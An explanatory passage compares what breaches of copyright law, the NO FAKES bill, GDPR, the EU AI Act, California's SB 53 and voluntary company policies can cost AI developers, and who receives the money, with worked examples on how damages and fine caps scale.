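An unclear duty matters more to a developer when misreading it is expensive. The amounts a developer might have to pay vary greatly, and so do the recipients.

| Law or policy | What a breach can cost | Who is paid |
|---|---|---|
| US copyright | $750 to $150,000 per work | The copyright owner |
| NO FAKES Act (still a bill) | Usually $5,000 to $25,000 per work or product, up to $750,000 for some online services | The person imitated, or another right holder |
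| GDPR | Fine of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover, plus damages | The state, and people who prove damage |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | The state |
| California's SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation | The state |
| A company's voluntary policy | No fixed penalty | Nobody |

Damages grow with the number of people wronged, while the maximum fine depends mostly on the size of the company. Suppose a developer with a turnover of €5 billion harms 500,000 people. If each has a claim worth €3,000, it owes €1.5 billion in damages. Under the AI Act's high-risk rules, a regulator could fine it at most €150 million, and that limit would be the same if it had harmed 500 people.

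These maximums are a poor guide to what developers actually pay. A court overturned the Italian fine against OpenAI, and European regulators have struggled to collect from Clearview. The Anthropic settlement is much larger than either. It arose under copyright law, which lets right holders sue for a fixed minimum without proving their losses, an option few other rights provide.

A company that breaks a purely voluntary policy owes the public nothing under the policy itself. It may lose customers or staff, and it could face a claim under ordinary consumer or securities law if it misled consumers or investors about its safeguards. A company can also usually avoid a breach by changing the policy first.

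A clear duty with a small penalty can influence a developer less than a vague duty with a large one. Suppose a developer thinks its use of personal data has a one-in-five chance of failing the legitimate-interests test. If the maximum fine is €200 million, its expected cost could be as high as €40 million, even though it may well be complying. In California, the fine for knowingly ignoring its published safety framework would be at most $1 million per violation.
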